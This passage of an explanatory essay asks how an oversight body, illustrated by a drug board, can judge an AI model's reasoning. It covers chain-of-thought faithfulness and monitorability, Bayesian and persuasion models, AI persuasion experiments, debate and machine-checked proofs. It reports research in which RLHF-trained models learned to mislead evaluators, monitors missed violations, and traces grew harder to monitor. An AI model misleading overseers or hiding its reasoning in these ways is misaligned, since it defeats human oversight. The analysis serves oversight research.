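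Li and colleagues want anyone who makes a claim about oversight to state which property they are claiming, which text they examined, and which links in the argument they tested and which they assumed. If a developer told the drug board that its model's reasoning was "transparent", the board could use these requirements to ask what the developer had tested. The members would learn little about whether the model's account of the dip was faithful from evidence that monitors catch the model deleting files.

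### What overseers get to see

Most overseers don't see everything the model wrote. Li and colleagues distinguish the internal computation, the raw trace, a processed version of the trace, and the explanation shown to users. A company that summarises a trace may cut hesitations and corrections that readers need to judge how confident to be, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. In the drug case, the model might write in its raw trace that the dip could be an error from one hospital's new laboratory equipment, then drop the idea without checking it. A summary might keep only the conclusion that the dip comes before heart trouble. Li and colleagues didn't test how much such summaries distort the trace. Many companies release nothing closer to the original than a summary, and others, like OpenAI with GPT-5.4, encrypt the trace.

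The raw traces may also be getting less informative. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. OpenAI also said that Astra can do many more tasks without writing any trace and has more control over what its traces contain. Google DeepMind says its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, but that the traces remain legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, though its audits, which still find unfaithful reasoning, find less of it in more capable models.

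Anthropic noted in 2025 that if a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing out intermediate steps, at least some of the reasoning that produces the answer has to happen in the text. As a model gets better at solving problems internally, fewer problems require written steps. The press has reported that Astra's design lets it do more reasoning internally, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. No company has confirmed releasing a leading model that replaces written reasoning altogether.

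Davies and Bearman ask developers to report five things about each model:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw traces and relevant details of the model's design
- how easily a person can read the traces
- how faithful they are, on tests that cover several ways of failing
- how much harmful behaviour monitors miss
- how much the trace adds to what a monitor can learn from the model's actions

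They found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five, although each item has appeared in at least one company's reports. The gap on faithfulness is especially relevant to a drug board. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't regularly include it in its safety reports. None of the three publishes a full set of tests. The companies also run most of the evaluations themselves, so outsiders can rarely check the figures.

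Developers have reason to keep raw traces private, since competitors could use them to train their own models and a trace may contain dangerous information that the model left out of its answer. Davies and Bearman therefore propose giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. This has some precedent, as several developers gave METR raw traces for a risk assessment in early 2026. A drug board that buys access to a commercial model would probably get only the answer and perhaps a summary of the trace.

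Even then, the board could run a version of the hint test that needs no trace. It could submit the same records with and without the remark about the chair's worry in its instructions, running each version several times because the model's answers vary. If the model recommended withdrawal in 18 of 20 runs with the remark and 7 of 20 without it, the members would know that the remark had influenced the advice, whatever justification the model gave. If the counts were 18 and 17, they would have little reason to worry about the remark, but they would still have learned nothing about influences that nobody had thought to remove.

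## What can overseers learn from a justification they cannot assess?

Even if this test shows that the remark about the chair makes no difference, the drug board's members still can't tell whether the dip is dangerous. They have only the model's recommendation and an argument they can't evaluate. These may still be useful, since people often learn from experts they don't understand.

### Taking someone's word for it

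Suppose you know nothing about fungi, and an expert tells you not to eat a mushroom you've picked. The poison in the mushroom is a reason not to eat it. Her warning is evidence that there is such a reason, though you may not know what it is. If she's mistaken and the mushroom is harmless, you were still sensible to leave it alone. Kearns and Star, who identify reasons with evidence of what you ought to do, would call the warning a reason too. But even on their view, knowing about the poison could let you do things that the warning alone doesn't.

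The warning adds little once you know the evidence behind it. If the cardiologist found the link between the dip and heart trouble in the hospital files, remembering the model's warning shouldn't make her much more confident. The warning was only a sign that such a link existed, so treating it as further evidence would count the same records twice. She would make a similar mistake if she treated the same warning from a second model that had read the same files as independent confirmation.

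Someone who has only the warning also can't work out its exceptions. Suppose a patient took potassium supplements in week four. A doctor who understood why the dip comes before heart trouble might know whether this patient's recovery in week five was reassuring, while a doctor relying on the model would have to ask it again.

### How much a convincing argument is worth

The board has the model's argument as well as its recommendation. How much the members should learn from the argument depends on how much more often they would see one like it when the model is right than when it is wrong. Bayes's rule makes this exact:

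odds after reading = odds before reading × (probability of the text if the model is right ÷ probability of the text if the model is wrong)

Suppose a board thinks a model's recommendation has a 50% chance of being right, and the model writes a convincing argument for 95% of its correct recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones. Statisticians call the ratio of these two rates the likelihood ratio. Out of 200 recommendations, 100 are right and 100 are wrong, so 95 correct ones and 80 wrong ones come with a convincing argument. Since only 95 of those 175 recommendations are correct, a convincing argument should raise the board's belief from 50% to only about 54%.

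If the model's errors tend to show in its arguments, it might argue convincingly for 90% of its correct recommendations and 10% of its wrong ones. Then 90 of every 100 convincing arguments support a correct recommendation, so a convincing argument should raise the board's confidence in the recommendation to 90%. This model argues convincingly for its correct recommendations slightly less often than the other model does, but the board learns much more from its arguments because it rarely argues convincingly for a wrong recommendation.

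An unconvincing argument can be more informative than a convincing one. In the first set of figures, 5 correct recommendations and 20 wrong ones come with unconvincing arguments, so an unconvincing argument should lower the board's belief that a recommendation is correct from 50% to 20%.

These figures depend on the reader. The same 200 arguments might give 95% and 80% for the chair, but 90% and 10% for a statistician who can spot the mistakes. In Li and colleagues' computer security study, the jury of models accepted 88% of the incorrect analyses as at least partly correct. Even if the jury had accepted every correct analysis, its approval would have raised a reader's confidence that an analysis was correct from 50% to only 53%.

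The drug board could estimate its own likelihood ratio from the model's twenty earlier warnings. Sixteen proved correct, so the members might be 80% confident in a new warning before they read the argument for it. Suppose they had found the arguments convincing for 15 of the 16 correct warnings and 3 of the 4 false alarms. The ratio would be 1.25, and another convincing argument would raise their confidence from 80% to 83%. But four false alarms are too few to give a reliable estimate. If the members had found the arguments for only two of the false alarms convincing, the new argument would raise their confidence to 88%. If they had found all four convincing, it would lower their confidence to 79%.

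An argument can be evidence in this way even if it is unfaithful. A model that made up its arguments after reaching its recommendations might still produce better arguments for right recommendations than for wrong ones. However, training could remove this difference. If a model learned to argue equally well for both, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the board should ignore its arguments, though experiments on persuasion suggest that people may find this hard to do.

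### Aumann's theorem

The board might hope to learn more by discussing the drug with the model until they agree. A theorem implies that two rational parties could reach agreement without showing each other their evidence. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. A prior is the set of probabilities someone assigns before getting any particular evidence. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on.

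In Aumann's illustration, two people regard every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as in this example, which has the same structure as one of Aumann's. Someone draws a card from four cards numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Bob want to know whether it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the number is above 2, and Bob learns only whether it is a 4. The card is a 1, so Ann's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability. But Bob doesn't know that Ann can work out his, because as far as he knows the card might be a 3, and then Ann couldn't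 tell whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

If they announce their numbers in turn, they come to agree without telling each other what they learned about the card. When Bob says 1/3, Ann learns that he hasn't seen a 4. If the card were a 3, she would now know that and say 0. When she says 1/2 again, Bob can rule out the 3, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

The proof starts with the set of possibilities consistent with what Ann and Bob commonly know. Ann's evidence divides this set into parts, and her probability for the event must be the same in every part, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. It is therefore also the event's probability in the whole set. The same argument applies to Bob. Since they have the same prior, the event has only one probability in that set, so Ann's and Bob's probabilities are equal.

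Econlib (2015), discussing a paper by the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, describes another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". If the drug board and the model met Aumann's conditions, the members could adopt their eventual shared probability without looking at any hospital records, but they would have only that number to show the manufacturer.

The conditions are hard to meet. Aumann says that two people who trust each other can make their probabilities common knowledge by telling each other what they are. A language model might give 80% in one conversation and 60% in the next, so it isn't clear which number, if any, summarises its information. Aumann also mentions that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly about probabilities. This could be evidence that their priors differ, or they may suspect each other of systematic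 errors. The cardiologist could likewise suspect that the model has different priors or makes systematic errors.

### When priors differ

Suppose the board and the model both start with a 50% probability that the painkiller is harmful. The model rates the dip in the records as four times more likely if the drug is harmful than if it is safe. The cardiologist thinks a quick recovery shows that the kidneys are coping well, and she persuades the board that the pattern is twice as likely if the drug is safe. After the same records, the model's probability that the drug is harmful is 80% and the board's is 33%. If each interpreted a second, independent pattern as they had the first, they would move further apart, to 94% for the model and 20% for the board.

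This doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem, because the two sides never had a common prior. They agreed on how likely the drug was to be harmful, but a prior also includes how likely the dip was if the drug was harmful and if it wasn't, and they disagreed about that.

The board can still learn something if it sets the dip aside and treats the model's recommendation itself as evidence. The model's track record may justify a good deal of confidence in the recommendation, even for someone who reads dips as the cardiologist does. The members can then replace an assumption about potassium that they can't check with one about the model's reliability that they can. The cardiologist could object that the record is a poor guide to this case because none of the twenty warnings in it depended on a reading that corrected itself.

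Alternatively, the two sides could keep talking until their views converged. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication this could take. Some earlier theories of AI alignment implicitly assume that people and machines share a prior, and Nayebi drops this assumption. For a broad class of ways to communicate, the number of bits the parties must exchange in the worst case grows at least in proportion to

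M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε))

where

- M is the number of questions they need to agree on
- N is the number of parties
- D is the number of possible states of the world that bear on a question
- ν is the distance between their priors
- ε is how close their final answers must be

To see what the distance means, suppose the model assigns the dip a probability of 40% if the drug is harmful and 10% if it is safe, while the board assigns 20% if it is harmful and 40% if it is safe. The drug may be harmful or safe and the dip may be present or absent, which gives four possible states. The table shows the probability each side assigns to each state.

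| State | Model | Board | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, dip | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Harmful, no dip | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Safe, dip | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| Safe, no dip | 45% | 30% | 15 points |

The differences add up to 50 points, so ν is 0.5 and D × ν is 2. If a dozen other readings also matter, and each may have shifted or not, there are 16,384 states. If ν stays the same, D × ν rises to 8,192. Tightening the required agreement from within 5 percentage points to within 1 raises log₂(1/ε) only from about 4.3 to 6.6. The formula leaves out constant factors, so these figures show how conversation length grows but can't predict the length of any particular conversation. They suggest that different background assumptions can lengthen a conversation much more than a demand for precision does.

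Nayebi also considers parties with limited computing power. Even for two agents with a common prior and very loose standards, the calculated upper limit for one procedure is more computing steps than there are atoms in the universe. A better procedure might need far fewer, but Nayebi proves that every procedure of this type needs exponentially many steps in some cases. Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives and concentrating on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. The drug board could follow this advice by trying to settle one question about kidney patients and leaving the rest of the model's views on medicine alone.

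Even a very long conversation might not help the board, because the two sides can tell each other only what one of them already knows, and neither knows whether the drug is harmful. To find out how often harmful drugs produce the dip, they would probably need to look at more drugs.

### The prosecutor and the judge

None of these calculations assumes that the model is trying to get the board to do something. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, ask how far someone can influence a rational person just by choosing what information she gets. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers both mistakes equally bad, so she convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

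The prosecutor decides what to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full result. If he investigates nothing, she always acquits. If his investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. He can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

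Out of 100 defendants, this investigation points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those 60 are guilty, which just meets the judge's standard, so she convicts them all, even though she knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. A result pointing to guilt is 7/3 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one, which is exactly enough to turn odds of 3 to 7 into even odds.

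The judge reasons correctly but gains nothing from the investigation. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right about the 70 innocent defendants. After the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 defendants and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right about 70.

She would do better if she could commit to a stricter standard. If the prosecutor knew that she would convict only when guilt was at least 90% likely, he could get only about 3 innocent defendants convicted, and she would be right in about 97 cases out of 100. An oversight body might similarly get better analyses by announcing a high standard of proof. But a drug board that acted only when harm was at least 90% likely would leave on sale a drug that was 80% likely to be deadly.

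A model can be in the prosecutor's position without wanting anything. If a developer rewarded it whenever boards followed its recommendations, training could favour analyses that were just persuasive enough. People can make such choices too, and *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara) gives a pharmaceutical company's choice of initial tests as an example of strategic experimentation. Kamenica (2019) reserves the term "Bayesian persuasion" for cases where the people receiving information understand how it was generated. The drug board might not know how the model chose its analysis or how many others it tried, in which case the term would not apply.

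### Reading silence

Another group of economic models is more encouraging. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) and a paper by Sanford Grossman from the same year study sellers who can hide information but can't lie about it. Milgrom concludes that buyers in these models assume anything a seller withholds is unfavourable to his product, so sellers have to disclose everything.

Suppose several developers sell models to drug boards, and each has measured how often its model's warnings are false alarms. The rate is equally likely to be 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%. A developer can publish its result or keep quiet, but it can't publish a false one. If every developer kept quiet, a board would assume the average of 30%. The developers at 10% and 20% would therefore publish, because their rates are lower. Boards would then assume an average of 40% for the developers that kept quiet, so the developer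 at 30% would publish too. That would raise the assumed average to 45%, and the developer at 40% would publish. Only a developer at 50% would have no reason to publish, and boards would correctly infer a rate of 50% from its silence.

A sceptical reader also pays attention to what a seller chooses to show. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart of the projected lifetime cost of one furnace. A buyer might ask why he brought this chart and whether he has charts for other furnaces.

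The argument is weaker when the reader has to make a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a board buys any model whose expected rate of false alarms is at most 25%. The four better developers could all truthfully say "at most 40%". If the board expected all four to say this, it would estimate the rate at 25% and buy from any of them, although only two have rates that low. Those two would have no reason to be more precise, because the board would buy from them anyway. Titova (2022), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, proves more generally that, under certain conditions, a sender whose reader chooses between two actions can do as well with verifiable information as the prosecutor does with his investigation. The board could prevent this by announcing that it will treat "at most 40%" as 40%.

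Announcing this policy works only if the board knows that a result exists. Suppose half the developers never measured their false alarm rates, which average 30%, and can't prove that they didn't. A developer might then be silent because it has no result to publish. Developers that measured rates of 10%, 20% or 30% would still publish. But boards would estimate a silent developer's rate at about 34%, so developers that measured 40% or 50% would be better off staying silent. Assuming the worst about every silent developer would be unfair to most of them.

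Outside auditors face this problem when a company has legitimate reasons to keep information secret. If OpenAI withholds a file from Apollo, for example, Apollo can't tell whether the file is embarrassing or just confidential.

A model that searches through data creates the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a test for one pattern comes out positive 90% of the time if a drug is harmful and 5% of the time if it is safe. If the drug board knows that the model tested only one pattern, a positive result should raise its belief that the drug is harmful from 50% to 95%. But suppose the model tested twenty independent patterns, only one of which could reveal real harm, and reported one that came out positive. Even if the drug were safe, at least one test would come out positive 64% of the time, so the same report should raise the board's belief to only about 60%. If the members don't know how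 many patterns the model tested, they can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

Secrecy of this kind can also hurt whoever is making the case. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) considers a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run others and report only the results it likes. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many other experiments the sender could run, and hiding results could benefit the sender, the sender does worse than if it could commit to running only the first. A developer whose model tested only one pattern would therefore benefit from a complete log that the board could inspect.

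A log is less useful to a board that lacks the relevant concepts. The board can ask about patterns it has heard of and count the entries in the log. But if the model left out an analysis of a pattern that medicine has no word for, nobody on the board would notice.

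## Can overseers be persuaded without being given a reason?

Suppose the drug board's members reread the model's argument, find it convincing and vote to withdraw the painkiller. They would probably say it gave them a reason. But an argument can also convince people because it is long, fluent or full of figures, and the members may not be able to tell which features convinced them.

### A test for persuasion

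One test is whether the text would have persuaded these readers as much if its conclusion were false. If the members would have been just as confident had the painkiller been safe and the model recommended withdrawing it anyway, their confidence doesn't depend on whether the drug is dangerous, and the text has persuaded them without getting them to respond to a reason.

The test is to work out what the model would have written if it had been wrong, and what the members would have found if they had looked into it. For example, the model's argument might have had a gap that the cardiologist would notice, or the files might have shown no dip. The model's words can't be held fixed, because the members would react to the same words in the same way whatever the drug did.

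A single case can't show whether readers are responding to a reason, because good evidence sometimes supports a false conclusion. For example, a well-run trial can make a safe drug look dangerous by chance, and a board that believes the trial is still responding to a reason. The test therefore needs many cases, just as estimating a likelihood ratio does. Readers fail it if the model's arguments persuade them as much when the model is wrong as when it is right.

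Readers can pass this test without understanding the text. If the model writes more hesitantly when it is wrong, members who respond to the hesitation will do well even if they know nothing about potassium. They will have a reason to rely on the model but no grounds they can cite. If readers fail the test, the text might still contain a sound argument that they can't tell from a bad one.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

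Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied AI persuasion on subjects much less technical than the drug board's. They ran four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a stance on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and rated it again. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes. Other participants chatted about a neutral topic, so that the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

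The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. In their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own chats. The table shows how many points each group moved participants on the 100-point scale, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

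| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the neutral chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. But among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

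The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

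The policy stances were not simply true or false, so the study can't show directly whether people would have resisted false conclusions. But Hackenburg and colleagues checked the individual claims, and accurate and inaccurate ones were about equally associated with persuasion. People who heard more inaccurate claims still felt they had learned a lot, and were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner had lied or made things up (the correlation between that suspicion and the share of inaccurate claims was 0.05).

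This is roughly what failing the test would look like for single claims, but there are two reasons to be cautious. An automated system checked the facts, and any mistakes it made would tend to hide a real difference between accurate and inaccurate claims. The researchers also didn't assign false claims at random, so other features of the conversations could have affected the results. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which chatbots persuaded some people to believe conspiracy theories and others to give them up, so a chatbot can apparently persuade people whether or not its conclusion is true.

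The experiment shows that short messages persuade people less, but not that people who read them are better at telling good arguments from bad ones. So limiting the model to short messages might not protect the drug board, and a shorter argument might leave out the fact that the cardiologist needed.

### What training on approval can do

In those experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade people. A model may also learn to do so without being told to, because developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an early experiment in which researchers trained a language model this way to answer questions and write programs. They concluded that the training had taught it to exploit its evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when it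 was wrong.

They also tried a perfect reward, which the model earned only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test, whatever anyone thought of the explanation. The model became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, its explanations were generally unconvincing because nothing in the training encouraged good ones, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

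The models are now old, so the experiment is poor evidence of how often current models mislead anyone. But it suggests that overseers need to know how a developer trained a model before they can interpret their reactions to its arguments. The drug board's members should give little weight to finding their model convincing if the developer rewarded it for convincing people, and little weight to finding its argument weak if it was rewarded only for being right about drugs.

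### People who decide with explanations

Studies of people making decisions with AI advice come closer to the board's situation. Many of them found that people make better decisions when the AI explains its recommendations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that earlier studies had found such improvements only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the two together. If an AI is right 90% of the time and its user 70%, anything that makes the user accept more of the AI's advice will probably improve her results, even a meaningless explanation.

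Bansal and colleagues therefore ran three sets of tasks with an AI about as accurate as the participants. The AI's advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. By the test above, the explanations persuaded people without helping them see when the AI was right.

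An explanation may not even need content to have this effect. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, mention earlier research in which explanations with no justifying content still led people to trust an AI system. In their own study, they compared readers with different backgrounds. One group was 96 university students taking a course in AI, and the other was 53 online workers who said they knew nothing about AI or programming. Both watched videos of three robots fetching food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots made identical moves, and succeeded and failed in the same way, but "thought out loud" differently:

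- One gave a justification for each move in ordinary English.
- Another only announced its moves, for example by saying "I will move right".
- The third showed a set of numbers, which were its estimates of how useful each possible move would be.

The researchers didn't tell anyone what the numbers were or which number belonged to which move, so the numbers explained very little. Yet the students rated the robot that showed numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves. The online workers didn't clearly rate any of the three robots as more intelligent, and they had more confidence in the robot that announced its moves than in the one that showed numbers. The students had nearly nine times the online workers' odds of ranking the numbers higher for understandability.

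Ehsan and colleagues analyzed the written comments and found that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, though for different reasons, and that the students were more inclined to trust them too much. The students had learned in their course that AI systems choose actions by calculating numbers like these, so they may have thought the display showed part of the robot's reasoning. Both groups also found meanings in the explanations that the researchers had not intended.

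The study measured impressions of cartoon robots, and the students differed from the online workers in more than their knowledge of AI. Still, its results make it harder to assume that technical training protects an overseer from empty explanations. The drug board's statistician might be too impressed by a table of risk estimates that the chair would ignore, and the cardiologist by a familiar story about kidneys and potassium that the statistician has no particular reason to like. If each asked the other what the explanation had added, both might become less confident.

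Using another model as the overseer may not solve the problem. Exame (2026) reports that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a monitor model missed more violations when it also read the acting model's reasoning. It isn't clear whether the reasoning misled the monitor or something else went wrong. But Exame also describes research presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in which reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they missed when they saw only the actions.

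### Persuasive texts can contain reasons

A model might still persuade people by telling them something true and relevant, since people who accept bad arguments will often accept good ones too. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites experiments by Lin and colleagues in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI agents persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. In the experiments on British policy, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, although others were far less so.

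Hackenburg and colleagues say at least three explanations fit their finding about the number of claims. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular reader. In both cases, people would be responding to what the claims say, though not necessarily to whether they are true. The third explanation is that people treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, so they would respond in much the same way to a long list of arguments they hadn't understood.

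Someone persuaded by the sheer number of claims may still gain reasons. If the 37 claims she heard were true and relevant, she can look them up afterwards and cite the best ones. The drug board is worse off if all the claims depend on a pattern its members can't identify, since they may have nothing to look up.

### Testing the board itself

The participants in these studies were mostly members of the public or students, with little at stake. The members of a drug board are experts who can ask for files, argue among themselves for weeks, and have to defend their decision in public. Their knowledge may help them resist persuasion. In the British policy experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But 5.4 points is still substantial, and the robot study suggests that some kinds of training can make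 people more impressed by an explanation, so the only way to learn how easily this board is persuaded is to test it.

Suppose it collects 40 old drug cases that its members don't remember and in which the truth later became clear. The model's recommendation was right in 20 and wrong in 20. For each case, a coin toss decides which of two panels sees only the recommendation and which also sees the argument. The table shows how many recommendations a panel might accept without the arguments, and two possible results with them. The numbers are scaled up as if the panel had judged all 40 cases both ways.

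| What the panel reads | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct decisions out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 14 | 8 | 26 |
| Argument too, first possible result | 18 | 12 | 26 |
| Argument too, second possible result | 18 | 5 | 33 |

In the first result, the arguments made the panel more willing to agree with the model, but the panel's decisions were no better. In the second, the panel accepted more of the right recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones, so something in the arguments helped it tell them apart. If the board had looked only at cases where the model was right, the two results would have looked the same.

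The board could have someone rewrite all the arguments in the same confident style to test whether the panel was responding to their substance or their tone. An editor could also replace the decisive step in some of the arguments with irrelevant figures of the same length. If these convinced the panel just as often, the decisive step wasn't what convinced it. In another version, the model could deliberately argue for the wrong answer as persuasively as it can. This would show how badly a deceptive model could mislead the board, though the model's unintentional mistakes are a better guide to ordinary use.

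With only forty cases, a drop from 8 wrong acceptances to 5 could easily be luck, so several national boards might need to pool their results. The panels should also follow the board's normal procedures, since discussion could expose a bad argument or spread one member's enthusiasm to the others. A more serious problem is that people were eventually able to resolve the old cases with known answers. A board could do well on these and still be helpless with a pattern that no human can pick out.

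The design also needs adapting for disagreements about values, where no later event will show who was right. If the question is how to weigh pain against four deaths a year, the board could have the model write the best case for withdrawing the drug and the best case for keeping it on sale, then give each to a different panel. Both texts might contain good reasons. But if each panel voted for the side it had read, the vote of a board that saw only one text would depend on which side the model chose to argue.

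## Can checking an argument replace sharing its background?

The board can learn from old cases how easily arguments mislead its members, but that won't help them assess a new argument. An alternative is to give them something they can check without understanding the rest of the argument. This works best in mathematics, because a computer can do the checking.

### Machine-checked proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its unreleased models. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Many of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which the author spells out every inference and a computer checks each one against fixed rules. If the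 check succeeds, a reader can accept the formal theorem without following the proof.

Mathematicians need a check like this because even experts struggle to read some of the papers. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible and said that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

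A reader still has to judge whether the formal theorem is the one she cares about. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a post about this from the Xena Project, a blog about Lean. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who knew only that the paper's code had passed a Lean check could easily assume that it proved the conjecture.

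Sometimes only a specialist would notice the difference between what a proof establishes and what its announcement suggests. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, a framework from particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, which is part of a famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critic's blog post, objects that the Lean code establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official problem description doesn't accept unless the solver also proves further properties. If the critic is right, the announcement would be misleading even if every line of the proof were correct.

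The formal proof may also differ from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) identifies such a mismatch in OpenAI's solution to a prize problem about the flow of fluids. An AI system that only has to produce code Lean accepts can replace a faulty step with a different, valid one, so the check supports the theorem but not the paper's argument for it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters to someone who wants to learn the method from the paper, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

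Some philosophers think a reader who relies on the check is missing something even when the statement is right. In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg argue that proofs by language models can never provide properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become, and that computer verification can't fix this. They discuss the Four Colour Theorem, which Appel and Haken proved in the 1970s by using a computer to check a huge number of cases. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had seen a proof of it. One proposed standard requires that an expert be able to become convinced by a proof just by considering each of its steps, and nobody could do that with all the cases.

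Tanswell and Berg also point out that a model learns from finitely many examples. It might have learned a concept that agrees with addition in every case anyone has checked but differs in the next one. This worry doesn't apply in the same way to Lean's checker, which follows rules people wrote instead of learning from examples. The worry does apply to a model that translates a theorem into Lean, so a person still needs to read the formal statement. Others have replied to Tymoczko that traditional proofs also depend on the empirical assumption that people calculated correctly.

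A drug board could probably do without properly mathematical justification, since it already acts on clinical trials, which don't provide it. The board's difficulty is that a Lean proof would cover so little of the model's argument. The model could prove that, given these records and this statistical method, the dip is associated with heart trouble. The proof would rule out mistakes in the calculation, but the members would still have to decide whether the records were accurate, whether the method was good, and whether the formal definition of a dip captured anything that matters to patients.

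### Debate

For claims without a formal proof, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two models argue in front of a human judge. A debate goes as follows:

1. Both models see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, in which each can attack the weakest step in the other's case.
3. They continue until the dispute comes down to a point that the judge can decide.
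4. The judge picks a winner, and developers use these verdicts to train the models.

In an example from "AI safety via debate", Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can check this without comparing everything about the two places. The debate proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

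Irving and colleagues use an example about counting primes to show how much a weak judge could achieve in principle. Suppose Alice says there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks how many are below 500 and how many are above. Her two answers have to add up to 169, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. They split that half of the range the same way and keep going until, after about ten rounds, they reach a single number, such as 561, that Alice has to call prime. The judge only has to add and to check that 561 is 3 × 11 × 17. With a range of a trillion numbers, the debate would take about forty rounds.

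The general result is about a judge H who can do only fairly quick calculations. Alice can win a debate about a question q if

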